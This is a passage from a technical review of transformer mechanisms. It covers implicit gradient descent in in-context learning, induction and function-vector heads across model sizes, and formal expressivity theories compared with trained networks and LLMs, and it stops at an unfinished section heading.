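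Another difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning is that fine-tuning sends errors from the output back to earlier layers, whereas information from a prompt moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Deutch and colleagues tried a form of gradient descent that updates each layer using only that layer's own prediction. Across six data sets, this raised the average similarity to in-context learning from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns. All four values are well below the maximum of 1.

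Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared learning from examples in the prompt with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. The order of examples in the prompt did affect LLaMA's output, and it mattered more than it did for fine-tuning methods that process examples one by one.

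Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next words after prompting and after fine-tuning. These lists overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning also worked poorly with few examples. On news classification, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. Prompting achieved accuracy comparable to the higher figure with far fewer than 512 examples.

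Some of Shen and colleagues' other objections are less convincing. They point out that the toy construction needs key and query matrices that are almost all zeros, unlike LLaMA's. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and matrices with far fewer zeros can give the same products. Shen and colleagues also object that the network would need the number of examples to apply the factor η/N. Softmax largely removes this problem, because its weights sum to 1 however many examples there are.

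### The case for a weaker claim

Defenders can reply that these tests mostly did not test the claim that the toy models support. In the construction, gradient descent acts on a small linear model implicit in the activations rather than on the transformer's own weights. In a deep network, the inputs to this linear model would be features that earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Shen and colleagues tried to account for it by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, but they could not search all the possible places for an implicit model. They also fine-tuned for 200 epochs, whereas the toy networks correspond to a few steps of gradient descent.

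The effect of example order is not decisive either, because Ding and colleagues' theory predicts it for causal attention. The original construction left out softmax, but this matters less now that several softmax heads have been found to learn something similar. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to classification and proposes that transformers may use gradient descent with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are.

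This reply defends the claim but makes it harder to test. One gradient step from zero weights gives the prediction (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_q), which is a sum of the labels weighted by each example's similarity to the query. Almost any attention head that copies labels from similar examples would fit that description. Testing the claim in an LLM requires specifying the implicit model, its inputs and the error it reduces.

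### An identity that holds for any network

A newer result looks like a proof that LLMs update their weights implicitly. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let A(x) be the attention output for the query alone and A(C, x) the output when the examples C come before it. Removing the examples and adding

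ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

to W leaves the MLP's input to its neurons unchanged, because (W + ΔW)A(x) = W A(C, x). The update has rank 1, and the authors extend the result to stacks of layers with residual connections.

The identity is easy to check with single numbers. If W is 3 and the examples raise the attention output from 2 to 5, the product is 15. Without the examples, the output is 2, so W would have to be 7.5 to give the same product. For another query, the examples might raise the output from 4 to 5, and W would have to be 3.75. The update depends on the query, unlike fine-tuning, which produces one set of weights for all queries.

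The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it cannot show that a model has learned to learn. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive updates as gradient descent, but they point out that this form follows from algebra, because any sequence of changes can be written as gradient steps if each step can have its own loss. They recover the ordinary regression loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights. In their experiments, the implicit updates resemble fine-tuning, but the transformers were trained on linear functions, so the experiments do not test the claim in pretrained LLMs.

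### Recognizing a task or working it out

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, an April 2026 study by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, suggests that there may be no single answer even for one small architecture. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states.

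When K was small, the networks memorized the processes. They used the prompt to identify which process had produced it, then retrieved the stored probabilities. When K was large, they worked out the probabilities from the prompt by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and checking what had followed, as an induction head does. For intermediate values of K, the networks first learned this general method and later replaced it with memorization. Gibson and colleagues traced the strategies to different circuits by cutting connections one at a time.

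The general method can also be described as gradient descent. If each state s_n is a one-hot vector, one step from zero on the squared error gives

W = (η/N) Σ s_{n+1} s_nᵀ

Each entry of this matrix is proportional to the number of times one state followed another, so the gradient step amounts to counting. The memorizing circuit does not fit this description, because it retrieves what training stored in the weights.

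An LLM could recognize a familiar task, such as naming opposites, and also learn an unfamiliar one from the examples. The evidence from LLaMA-7B and the 1.3-billion-parameter models counts against the idea that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. These studies did not test whether LLMs run gradient descent on a small implicit model, and the answer may differ from task to task.

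## Do attention circuits found in small models reappear in large ones?

Any algorithm for in-context learning must rely partly on attention, because only attention moves information from the examples in a prompt to the question at the end. The best-known circuit for this uses induction heads, which researchers first found in toy transformers. Language models form induction heads too, but in models with more than a billion parameters, the heads that matter most for learning a task from a few examples seem to be mostly different.

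### From one layer to two

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers. A model with no layers can use only the current token to predict the next one, so it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

One attention layer adds what the authors call skip-trigrams. A head attends from the current token to an earlier one and makes certain next tokens more likely. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", the head may raise the score of "mind". For an earlier token a, a current token b and a next token c, the effect has roughly the form

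f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

No term directly connects b ("in") and c ("mind"). A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, and Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. Most heads were copying heads, which raise the score of the token they attend to, but only where that token was a plausible continuation in the training text.

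In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head. In the two-layer model analysed in detail, a first-layer head recorded at each position which token came before it. Some second-layer heads used this information to work as induction heads. In the sequence "Zara Quill met Zara", an induction head at the second "Zara" attends to "Quill", because "Quill" is marked as following "Zara", and makes the model more likely to predict "Quill" next.

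| Position | Token | What the first-layer head writes | Does it match "Zara"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zara | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | Quill | "comes after Zara" | yes |
| 3 | met | "comes after Quill" | no |
| 4 | Zara | "comes after met" | no |

At position 4, the induction head's query represents the current token, "Zara", while its keys represent the information in the third column. The head therefore attends to position 2 and copies "Quill", raising that token's score as the next token. This can happen even if the two names never occurred together in the training text. When Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right positions. Most other heads in the model continued to act like skip-trigrams.

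### What a single layer lacks

In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 can depend on "Quill" and on the position, but not on the token before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, worked out how large a single layer would have to be to get around this. If it has h heads, m embedding dimensions and p bits of precision, and always solves the task on sequences of n tokens, then

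h · m · p ≥ c · n

for some constant c. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with a precision that grows as log n. Doubling the length of the text doubles the minimum size of the one-layer model, but a two-layer model needs only a few more bits of precision.

The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one and can send only one message, so the message must contain at least k bits. They now build a sequence together. Bob writes a symbol before each of Alice's bits, "?" before the one he wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

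0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The correct output at the end is the token that followed the earlier "?", which is Bob's bit.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the final position is a weighted average over the tokens, and Alice can calculate her own tokens' contribution without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends Bob the average over her tokens and their total weight. This takes about h · m · p bits and lets him work out the transformer's answer. If the transformer were much smaller than the bound, Bob could get the answer from fewer than k bits, which is impossible. The argument fails for two layers because the keys in the second layer can combine Alice's tokens with Bob's. Two layers are enough even if the head has to match several preceding tokens instead of one, according to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025).

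The theorem doesn't explain why small one-layer models fail on short texts. For a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product of those three values is about 147,000, far more than the 512 tokens of context used in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The one-layer models in that paper still formed no induction heads. Training may be the greater obstacle. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task, while two-layer ones could learn it.

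A small change to the architecture makes the second layer unnecessary. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

k_j ← σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_{j−1}

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and α is a number that each head learns. The key at "Quill" can now contain "Zara" without an earlier head. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Depth matters for induction because standard attention has no other easy way to include the preceding token in a key.

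The way a model represents positions can also change the circuit. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that it sometimes uses a different method that relies on this information. In the example, an earlier head would find the first "Zara" and copy its position, 1, to the last token. The induction head would then attend to position 1 + 1 = 2. The output is the same, but the earlier head passes different information to the induction head. This method could not have appeared in the toy models, because they do not put positions into the residual stream.

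### From copying to learning from context

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither this rise nor the formation of induction heads.

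Some of these heads did more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the test on random tokens also matched words between English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words, such as a month and an animal or a colour and a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories. Literal copying may thus be a special case of finding a similar situation earlier in the text and predicting what followed it.

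The paper's own ratings show how the evidence weakened as the models became larger.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the full-scale models. They had one training run per model and, for large models, only about 15 snapshots from each run. Induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, but this timing could also have another cause. The models may have been learning to combine heads across layers in many ways at that point, and induction heads may be the easiest of these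 combinations to detect.

Later studies ablated induction heads in larger models, but on tasks that strongly favour copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

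### Heads that carry the task

A list of opposites such as "hot: cold" and "big: small" shows a model the task but doesn't contain the next answer, so the model can't find it by copying text from the list. Earlier work had found function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

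They identified induction heads by their attention to the right token in a repeated random sequence. Finding function-vector heads took three steps:

- Record a head's average output over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving opposites.
- Shuffle the answers in such prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
- Insert the recorded average into the head and measure how much the score of the correct answer rises.

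Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, which seems to support the earlier view.

However, the two scores are correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, although the top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the other five. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation of each kind of head while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads was then about as harmless as ablating random heads, while ablating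 function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. In the smallest model, ablating either kind had similar effects, and the gap widened with model size.

Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of metric. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Copying helps predict ordinary text because names and phrases often repeat, whereas few-shot tasks, which the prompt demonstrates with a few examples, usually require the model to identify how each question relates to its answer.

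The comparison gives function-vector heads an advantage. Yin and Steinhardt selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens, but selected function-vector heads by their effect on answers in few-shot prompts, which is close to what the ablation test measures. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but cannot remove it. Still, the same pattern in 12 models is good evidence that induction heads are not the main cause of few-shot accuracy in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. This has not been tested in frontier models.

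The two kinds of head also appear to be related in training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head developed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions and only appear to lose induction because their attention becomes more varied.

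Preventing induction heads from forming would test whether they are a necessary step, but this is difficult. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), resetting the weights of induction heads during training made the model form more of them than it otherwise would have. Penalizing the usual attention pattern did not stop models from learning to repeat random sequences. They learned to read the necessary information from neighbouring positions instead, a solution that a search for the usual pattern would have missed.

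In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) also found "concept" induction heads, which copy whole words, including multi-token ones, and help translate words. These work in parallel with the ordinary induction heads, which copy token by token. When the researchers ablated the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The original toy circuit therefore describes only one of at least two ways language models copy.

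### Adding depth by copying layers

A model's reliance on induction heads also depends on how its layers were built up. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three 36-layer designs based on a 3-billion-parameter model. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second started with four layers and grew by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, whose copies then trained separately. The third, a "looped" model, had only 28 different layers and ran eight of them twice.

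Ablating induction heads worsened few-shot performance and late-token prediction more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads also remained important. In the grown model, most strong induction heads descended from heads that already showed induction behaviour early in growth, and duplicating the layers had spread them through the network.

The main comparison used one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the result. But all three models saw the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, so differences in the data can't explain it. If the result holds up, even two models of equal depth and similar size can rely on induction heads to different degrees.

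### What stays the same from one model to another

According to Trott, induction heads in different models match in four of the five ways that components can be "the same": function, depth, timing in training and connections. The evidence is broadest for function. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured induction scores in eight small open models, and the best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. The evidence on connections is weaker, because GPT-2's heads can produce the same behaviour by passing on positions instead of tokens.

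The standard induction circuit also depends on previous-token heads, which Trott followed through training. The average correlation between their training curves was 0.99 for different seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for different sizes. In larger models, these heads developed more abruptly, and the strongest ones attended more strongly to the previous token. Their location varied even among 14-million-parameter models, where the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

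This study used many seeds, which guards unusually well against chance results, but all 36 models come from one family. According to Trott, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also found that several circuits developed similarly in Pythia models of different sizes.

The circuit for completing sentences with the right name varies more between models. A toy transformer trained only on this task used two heads, but in GPT-2 small, researchers found several kinds, including heads that copy the right name, heads that suppress the wrong one, and backups for the name-copying heads. Because the toy model's task followed a fixed template, its circuit shows the minimum such a task requires but doesn't show what a model trained on ordinary text will use.

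### When heads share their keys and values

Many recent language models replace standard multi-head attention with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table gives the number of ablations needed to remove 80% of each model's performance on three tasks.

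| Model | Attention | Completing names | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | multi-head | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | multi-head | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | multi-head | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than model size. If so, many large models could be easier to analyse than researchers assume. But the ablations in Qwen2.5 and Pythia are not equivalent. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven query heads share each set of keys and values, and according to the paper's appendix, ablating a shared set disables all seven. Six ablations could therefore disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh had to ablate in Pythia-6.9B.

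The single ablations that remove factual recall in the two larger Qwen models may not be evidence of a concentrated circuit either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same group of heads in the first attention layer is the most important for both names and facts. Ablating it may disrupt early processing that many tasks require. The control ablations of heads in other layers do not rule this out.

Other numbers depend on the test. The table's factual-recall numbers use only facts that all models in a family know. With the larger set of facts that Pythia-6.9B knows, its number falls from 93 to 4. The paper's text also gives eight ablations for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, while its table gives one. Venkatesh reports no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, but in *Reading Without a Reader* it had the highest induction score of all eight models. Pythia-160M did far worse than random guessing in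 Venkatesh's test, which suggests a problem with the test rather than a missing head.

The Pythia and Qwen models also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. With only two families, the study cannot separate these causes, so its main conclusion is best treated as a hypothesis. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical models with each type of attention and count the disabled query heads in the same way.

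### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Even within a single model, an attention head can pass several causal tests without having the role researchers assign to it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using prompts that asked for simple calculations and comparisons with numbers, dates and times. Quirke looked for heads where ablation harmed one type of prompt more than others, a probe could read the requested operation from the head's activations, and restoring those activations repaired the damage.

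The final test moved a head's activations from one prompt to another. If a head in Qwen represents "add these times", moving its activations into a prompt about subtraction should push the model towards adding. For the leading head in this task, the move raised the log-probability of the answer to the original addition problem by 1.21. That increase would have looked like a successful transfer without a control, but activations from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised the log-probability by 1.34. The head was apparently carrying general information about the prompt, not the instruction to add.

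None of the heads that Quirke tested this way passed. Quirke ran the complete test on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task type, with 25 items per type, so the result shows that such failures occur but not how common they are. The result also concerns transfer between prompts, so it is not direct evidence of whether a head's role carries over from one model to another.

The method can sometimes detect a task representation that can be moved between prompts. Adding a function vector to a prompt that did not specify the task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt requested the opposite task. When a transfer fails, the head may therefore still carry task information that the prompt's own instruction overrode.

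Quirke also trained a two-layer toy transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 10 with three seeds. All three networks learned both operations perfectly, but only one formed a compact representation of the requested operation that could override the instruction in another prompt. A study with a single seed could have reported either that this representation was the mechanism for the task or that it was absent.

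## Do theorems about transformers predict what language models can do?

The theorem that a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the text to perform induction is one of many about what transformers can compute. These theorems cover inputs of every length, including lengths that nobody could test. But each one describes an idealized transformer, with assumptions about how attention works, how precisely the network stores numbers and how large it may grow. Theorists who made different assumptions have reached opposite conclusions about whether transformers can perform the same task.

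*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with trained networks. No theory predicted all the results, and LLMs failed at some tasks that small transformers learned.

### How assumptions set the verdict

In the majority task, the network receives a string of bits and outputs whether at least half of them are 1. Suppose a head uses *uniform attention*, which gives every token the same weight, and its value is 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, the head returns the average of these values, 0.6. The MLP only has to compare that number with 0.5, so one layer is enough for strings of any length.

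Many theorems instead assume *hard attention*, where each head takes information from exactly one position. After two layers with four heads each, the last position has received the contents of at most 25 tokens. Which tokens the heads select can also reveal something about the rest of the string, but not enough for any hard-attention transformer of fixed depth to solve majority at every length. Real transformers use softmax attention, which is uniform when all scores are equal and nearly hard when one score is far above the others.

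What a transformer can compute also depends on its numerical precision. If the network rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of bits, even a softmax transformer cannot solve majority for arbitrarily long strings. Theorists who want to avoid this usually let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Uniform attention is weak at retrieval by content. Altabaa and colleagues analysed a task with L = 2^m pairs, each made of a key (a list of m entries, all +1 or −1) and a value (+1 or −1). A query at the end repeats one key, and the network has to return that key's value. A softmax head can compare the query with every key and score each key by how many entries match. With suitable scaling, the matching pair gets at least 41% of the attention and all the other pairs together get at most 17%. The rest goes to the query, which has the value 0, so the matching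 pair determines the sign of the head's output. The network needs a width of only m + 2.

Uniform attention cannot adapt to the query, so the network has to summarize the whole list before it knows which value it will need. A summary made of s counts, each between 0 and L, can take at most (L + 1)^s different values, but there are 2^L possible lists of values. Therefore

s ≥ L / log₂(L + 1)

For 1,024 pairs, this means at least 103 counts, while the softmax head needs a width of 12. For about a million pairs, it means more than 52,000 counts, while the head needs a width of 22. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) had proved that a model based on counting can simulate any fixed-precision softmax transformer without extra depth. The two results are consistent because the simulation may be exponentially larger than the original transformer.

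### Existence and learning

Most of these theorems concern *expressivity*, or whether any weights would let a transformer solve a given problem. Some are upper bounds, which show that transformers of a certain kind can solve only problems in some class, though they may not be able to solve all of them. Others are lower bounds, which construct a transformer for each problem in a class but leave open whether transformers can also solve problems outside it.

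*Learnability* is the separate question of whether training finds such weights. A standard example of the difference is parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Softmax transformers that solve it exist, but training rarely finds them.

One explanation, from Hahn and Rofin (2024), uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For five bits, the average sensitivity of parity is 5, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority it is 1.9, because a single bit matters only when the vote is close. For 256 bits, it is 256 for parity and about 13 for majority. Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes a very sensitive function, small changes to its weights greatly change its outputs. The solution is then a narrow minimum of the loss, which gradient descent is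 unlikely to find.

### A theory of length generalization

Someone who trains a network on short inputs also needs to know whether it will work on longer ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connected this question to C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs researchers can translate into transformers. Its main operation counts how many tokens so far have some property. Majority, for example, takes two counts and a comparison:

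ones(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that contain 1

zeros(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that contain 0

answer(i) = (zeros(i) ≤ ones(i))

An extended version of C-RASP can also look back a fixed distance and recognize positions that recur periodically. Huang and colleagues considered an idealized learner that sees every input up to length n/2 and chooses nearly the simplest transformer, by a particular measure, that answers them all correctly. If the extended C-RASP can express the task and n is large enough, the chosen transformer will also answer all inputs up to length n correctly.

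No such program exists for parity, adding long numbers, or copying strings with repeated tokens. The proof for copying again imagines Alice and Bob, now with each holding half of the input. For any task in extended C-RASP, Alice needs to send Bob only about log n bits for him to continue the computation. But for Bob to check whether his half repeats hers, she would have to send her entire half.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 simple formal languages. They found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. As the theory predicted, the transformers generalized to longer strings in the 13 languages with programs and failed in the other four. *Circuit complexity*, the basis of several rival theories, predicted these results much less well.

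Real training differs from the idealized learner, which is given all short inputs and fits them perfectly. The guarantee also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know, but reports that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for every program. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantee covers only transformers with absolute positional encodings or no positional encodings.

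A positional encoding gives a transformer information about where its tokens are. Absolute encodings add a vector for each position, while relative ones adjust the attention scores according to the distance between tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover the rotary encodings used in many LLMs, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues asked each theory whether it calls a task easy or hard, and proved the missing answers themselves. Their seven theories are:

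- **Star-free** describes hard attention to earlier tokens, without positional encodings. Such a transformer can track the order of events but cannot count in cycles.
- **AC⁰** limits hard attention over the whole input to what circuits of fixed depth can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates.
- **TC⁰** adds gates that switch on when a weighted sum passes a threshold. These circuits can simulate softmax attention.
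- **C-RASP**, here in its basic version without the extra position operations, describes what a transformer can do by counting earlier tokens.
- **MPC**, or massively parallel computation, treats a transformer as a group of computers with small memories. They exchange messages in a fixed number of rounds and compute without limit in between.
- **BAPO**, or bounded attention prefix oracle, cuts the input in two and lets only a short summary and a few selected tokens pass from the first part to the second.
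- **Sensitivity** calls a task hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. It is the only one of the seven that concerns learning, and it applies only to tasks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

The first experiment used transformers with four layers and a width of 256, each trained on inputs of a single size between 8 and 256, with 256 to 65,536 examples. A task counted as learned if, at size 256, the best of five seeds scored at least 90% for at least one number of training examples. For most tasks, the score is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gets 0% and perfect accuracy gets 100%. The second experiment used transformers trained on inputs of sizes 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, with three network sizes and nine positional encodings for each. Here, a task counted as learned only if a single trained network scored at least 90% at every tested size.

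The third experiment tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tasks, with reasoning switched off in the models that had it. All five are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Each prompt explained the task and included three solved examples. A task counted as solved if at least one model scored 90% at size 128. The table shows most of the 19 tasks.

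| Task | Theories that call it hard | Small network, same size | Small network, longer inputs | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? | none | solved | solved | solved |
| Majority | Star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | solved | solved | failed |
| Parity | Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP, Sensitivity | failed | failed | failed |
| Parity of two hidden, fixed positions | none | solved | solved | not tested |
| Symbol at a requested position | Star-free, C-RASP | solved | not comparable | failed |
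| Binary addition | Star-free, C-RASP, BAPO | failed | failed | failed |
| Nested brackets of one type, limited depth | none | solved | failed | failed |
| The same with unlimited depth | Star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | failed | solved | failed |
| Induction, one hop | C-RASP | solved | solved | failed |
| Induction, two or three hops | C-RASP | failed | failed | failed |
| Does this graph contain a given link? | Star-free, C-RASP | failed | failed | solved |
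| Does a path connect two points? | all that apply | failed | failed | failed |

No theory's predictions completely match any of the three result columns. The next table gives the number of correct predictions across all 19 tasks. The last row gives the score for calling every task hard.

| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | LLMs (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
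| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

In the first experiment, C-RASP gave the best predictions for small transformers, and only Star-free came close. For LLMs, however, no theory predicted results as well as simply expecting failure.

"Hard" predictions were more reliable than "easy" ones. Across the seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions agreed with the first experiment, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. For LLMs, 38 of 40 "hard" predictions and 11 of 69 "easy" ones agreed, partly because LLMs failed nearly every task. Altabaa and colleagues explain that many "easy" predictions come from handmade constructions, which training may never find, while others mean only that an upper bound does not exclude the task.

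The majority result is evidence against hard attention as a model of real transformers. There is also evidence against uniform attention, because the networks did much worse on many tasks when all their heads were forced to attend uniformly.

### Failures of training

Four theories correctly predict that parity is hard, but three of them probably give the wrong reason. The small transformers trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings and got only 49.7% to 59.1% of those examples right. There are just 256 such strings, so a network could have solved the task by storing a table. The failure must therefore come from training, not from a limit on what transformers can express, which supports the sensitivity account. These runs lasted 2,048 steps and used no weight decay. Grokking experiments show that networks can generalize much later than that, so longer training might have changed some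 of the failures.

Checking whether a graph contains a given link requires only a search through a list, yet the small transformers failed to learn it when trained only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then placed the question before the list and trained the network to indicate, at each link, whether it was the one in question. The networks then learned the task at every size except 128, where the best score was 87%. They needed 4,096 examples up to size 32 and 16,384 at sizes 64 and 256. Because the researchers changed both the order and the training signal, it isn't clear which helped more.

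In other tasks, the results depended on the amount of data or the random seed. When small transformers had to retrieve two or three bits and check whether all were 1, they succeeded only up to sizes between 16 and 64, but they improved with more examples. Accuracy on binary addition also rose with more data and varied widely between seeds. A failed run in either task is therefore weak evidence of a limit.

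The positional encoding that worked differed from task to task. Sinusoidal encodings, which are absolute, worked on longer inputs when the task was to find the symbol at a requested position, as long as that position was among the first 20. Relative encodings worked for one-hop induction. For brackets nested to unlimited depth, the only model that succeeded had no positional encoding, just an extra token marking the start of the input. That was one seed in one of 27 configurations, so "solved" in the table sometimes means that training can find a solution but seldom does.

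The bracket result fits C-RASP, which solves the task by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. But none of the seven theories predicts which encoding will lead training to the solution.

### Is C-RASP wrong about induction?

One hop of induction finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last token and returns the token after it. In the sequence c a b d a c a, the previous "a" is in fifth place, so the answer is "c". A second hop starts from that "c", finds the earlier "c" in first place and returns the "a" after it.

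C-RASP predicts that even one hop is hard, because counting can establish that "a" came before "b" once and before "c" once, but not which pair came last. Small transformers learned one hop at every size, and in five of the 27 configurations they generalized to inputs eight times longer than those in training. Altabaa and colleagues take this as evidence that a theory of transformers needs to include attention that depends on content. The networks succeeded at two hops only at size 8 and never at three, although both tasks should be easy according to every theory other than C-RASP that makes a prediction.

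The success with one hop is a weaker counterexample than it appears. The random sequences used only four symbols and never repeated a symbol immediately, so a symbol's previous occurrence was four tokens back on average and at most eight back in 94% of cases. A network that looked back only eight tokens could therefore pass the 90% threshold at any length. The extended C-RASP can express that shortcut, though not the exact task. A fairer test would put the previous occurrence further away than any distance seen in training.

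The exact definition of the task also matters. Huang and colleagues showed that extended C-RASP can express induction if every token occurs only once before the query. It can also predict each next token in proportion to how often that token followed the current one.

### Small transformers and LLMs fail at different tasks

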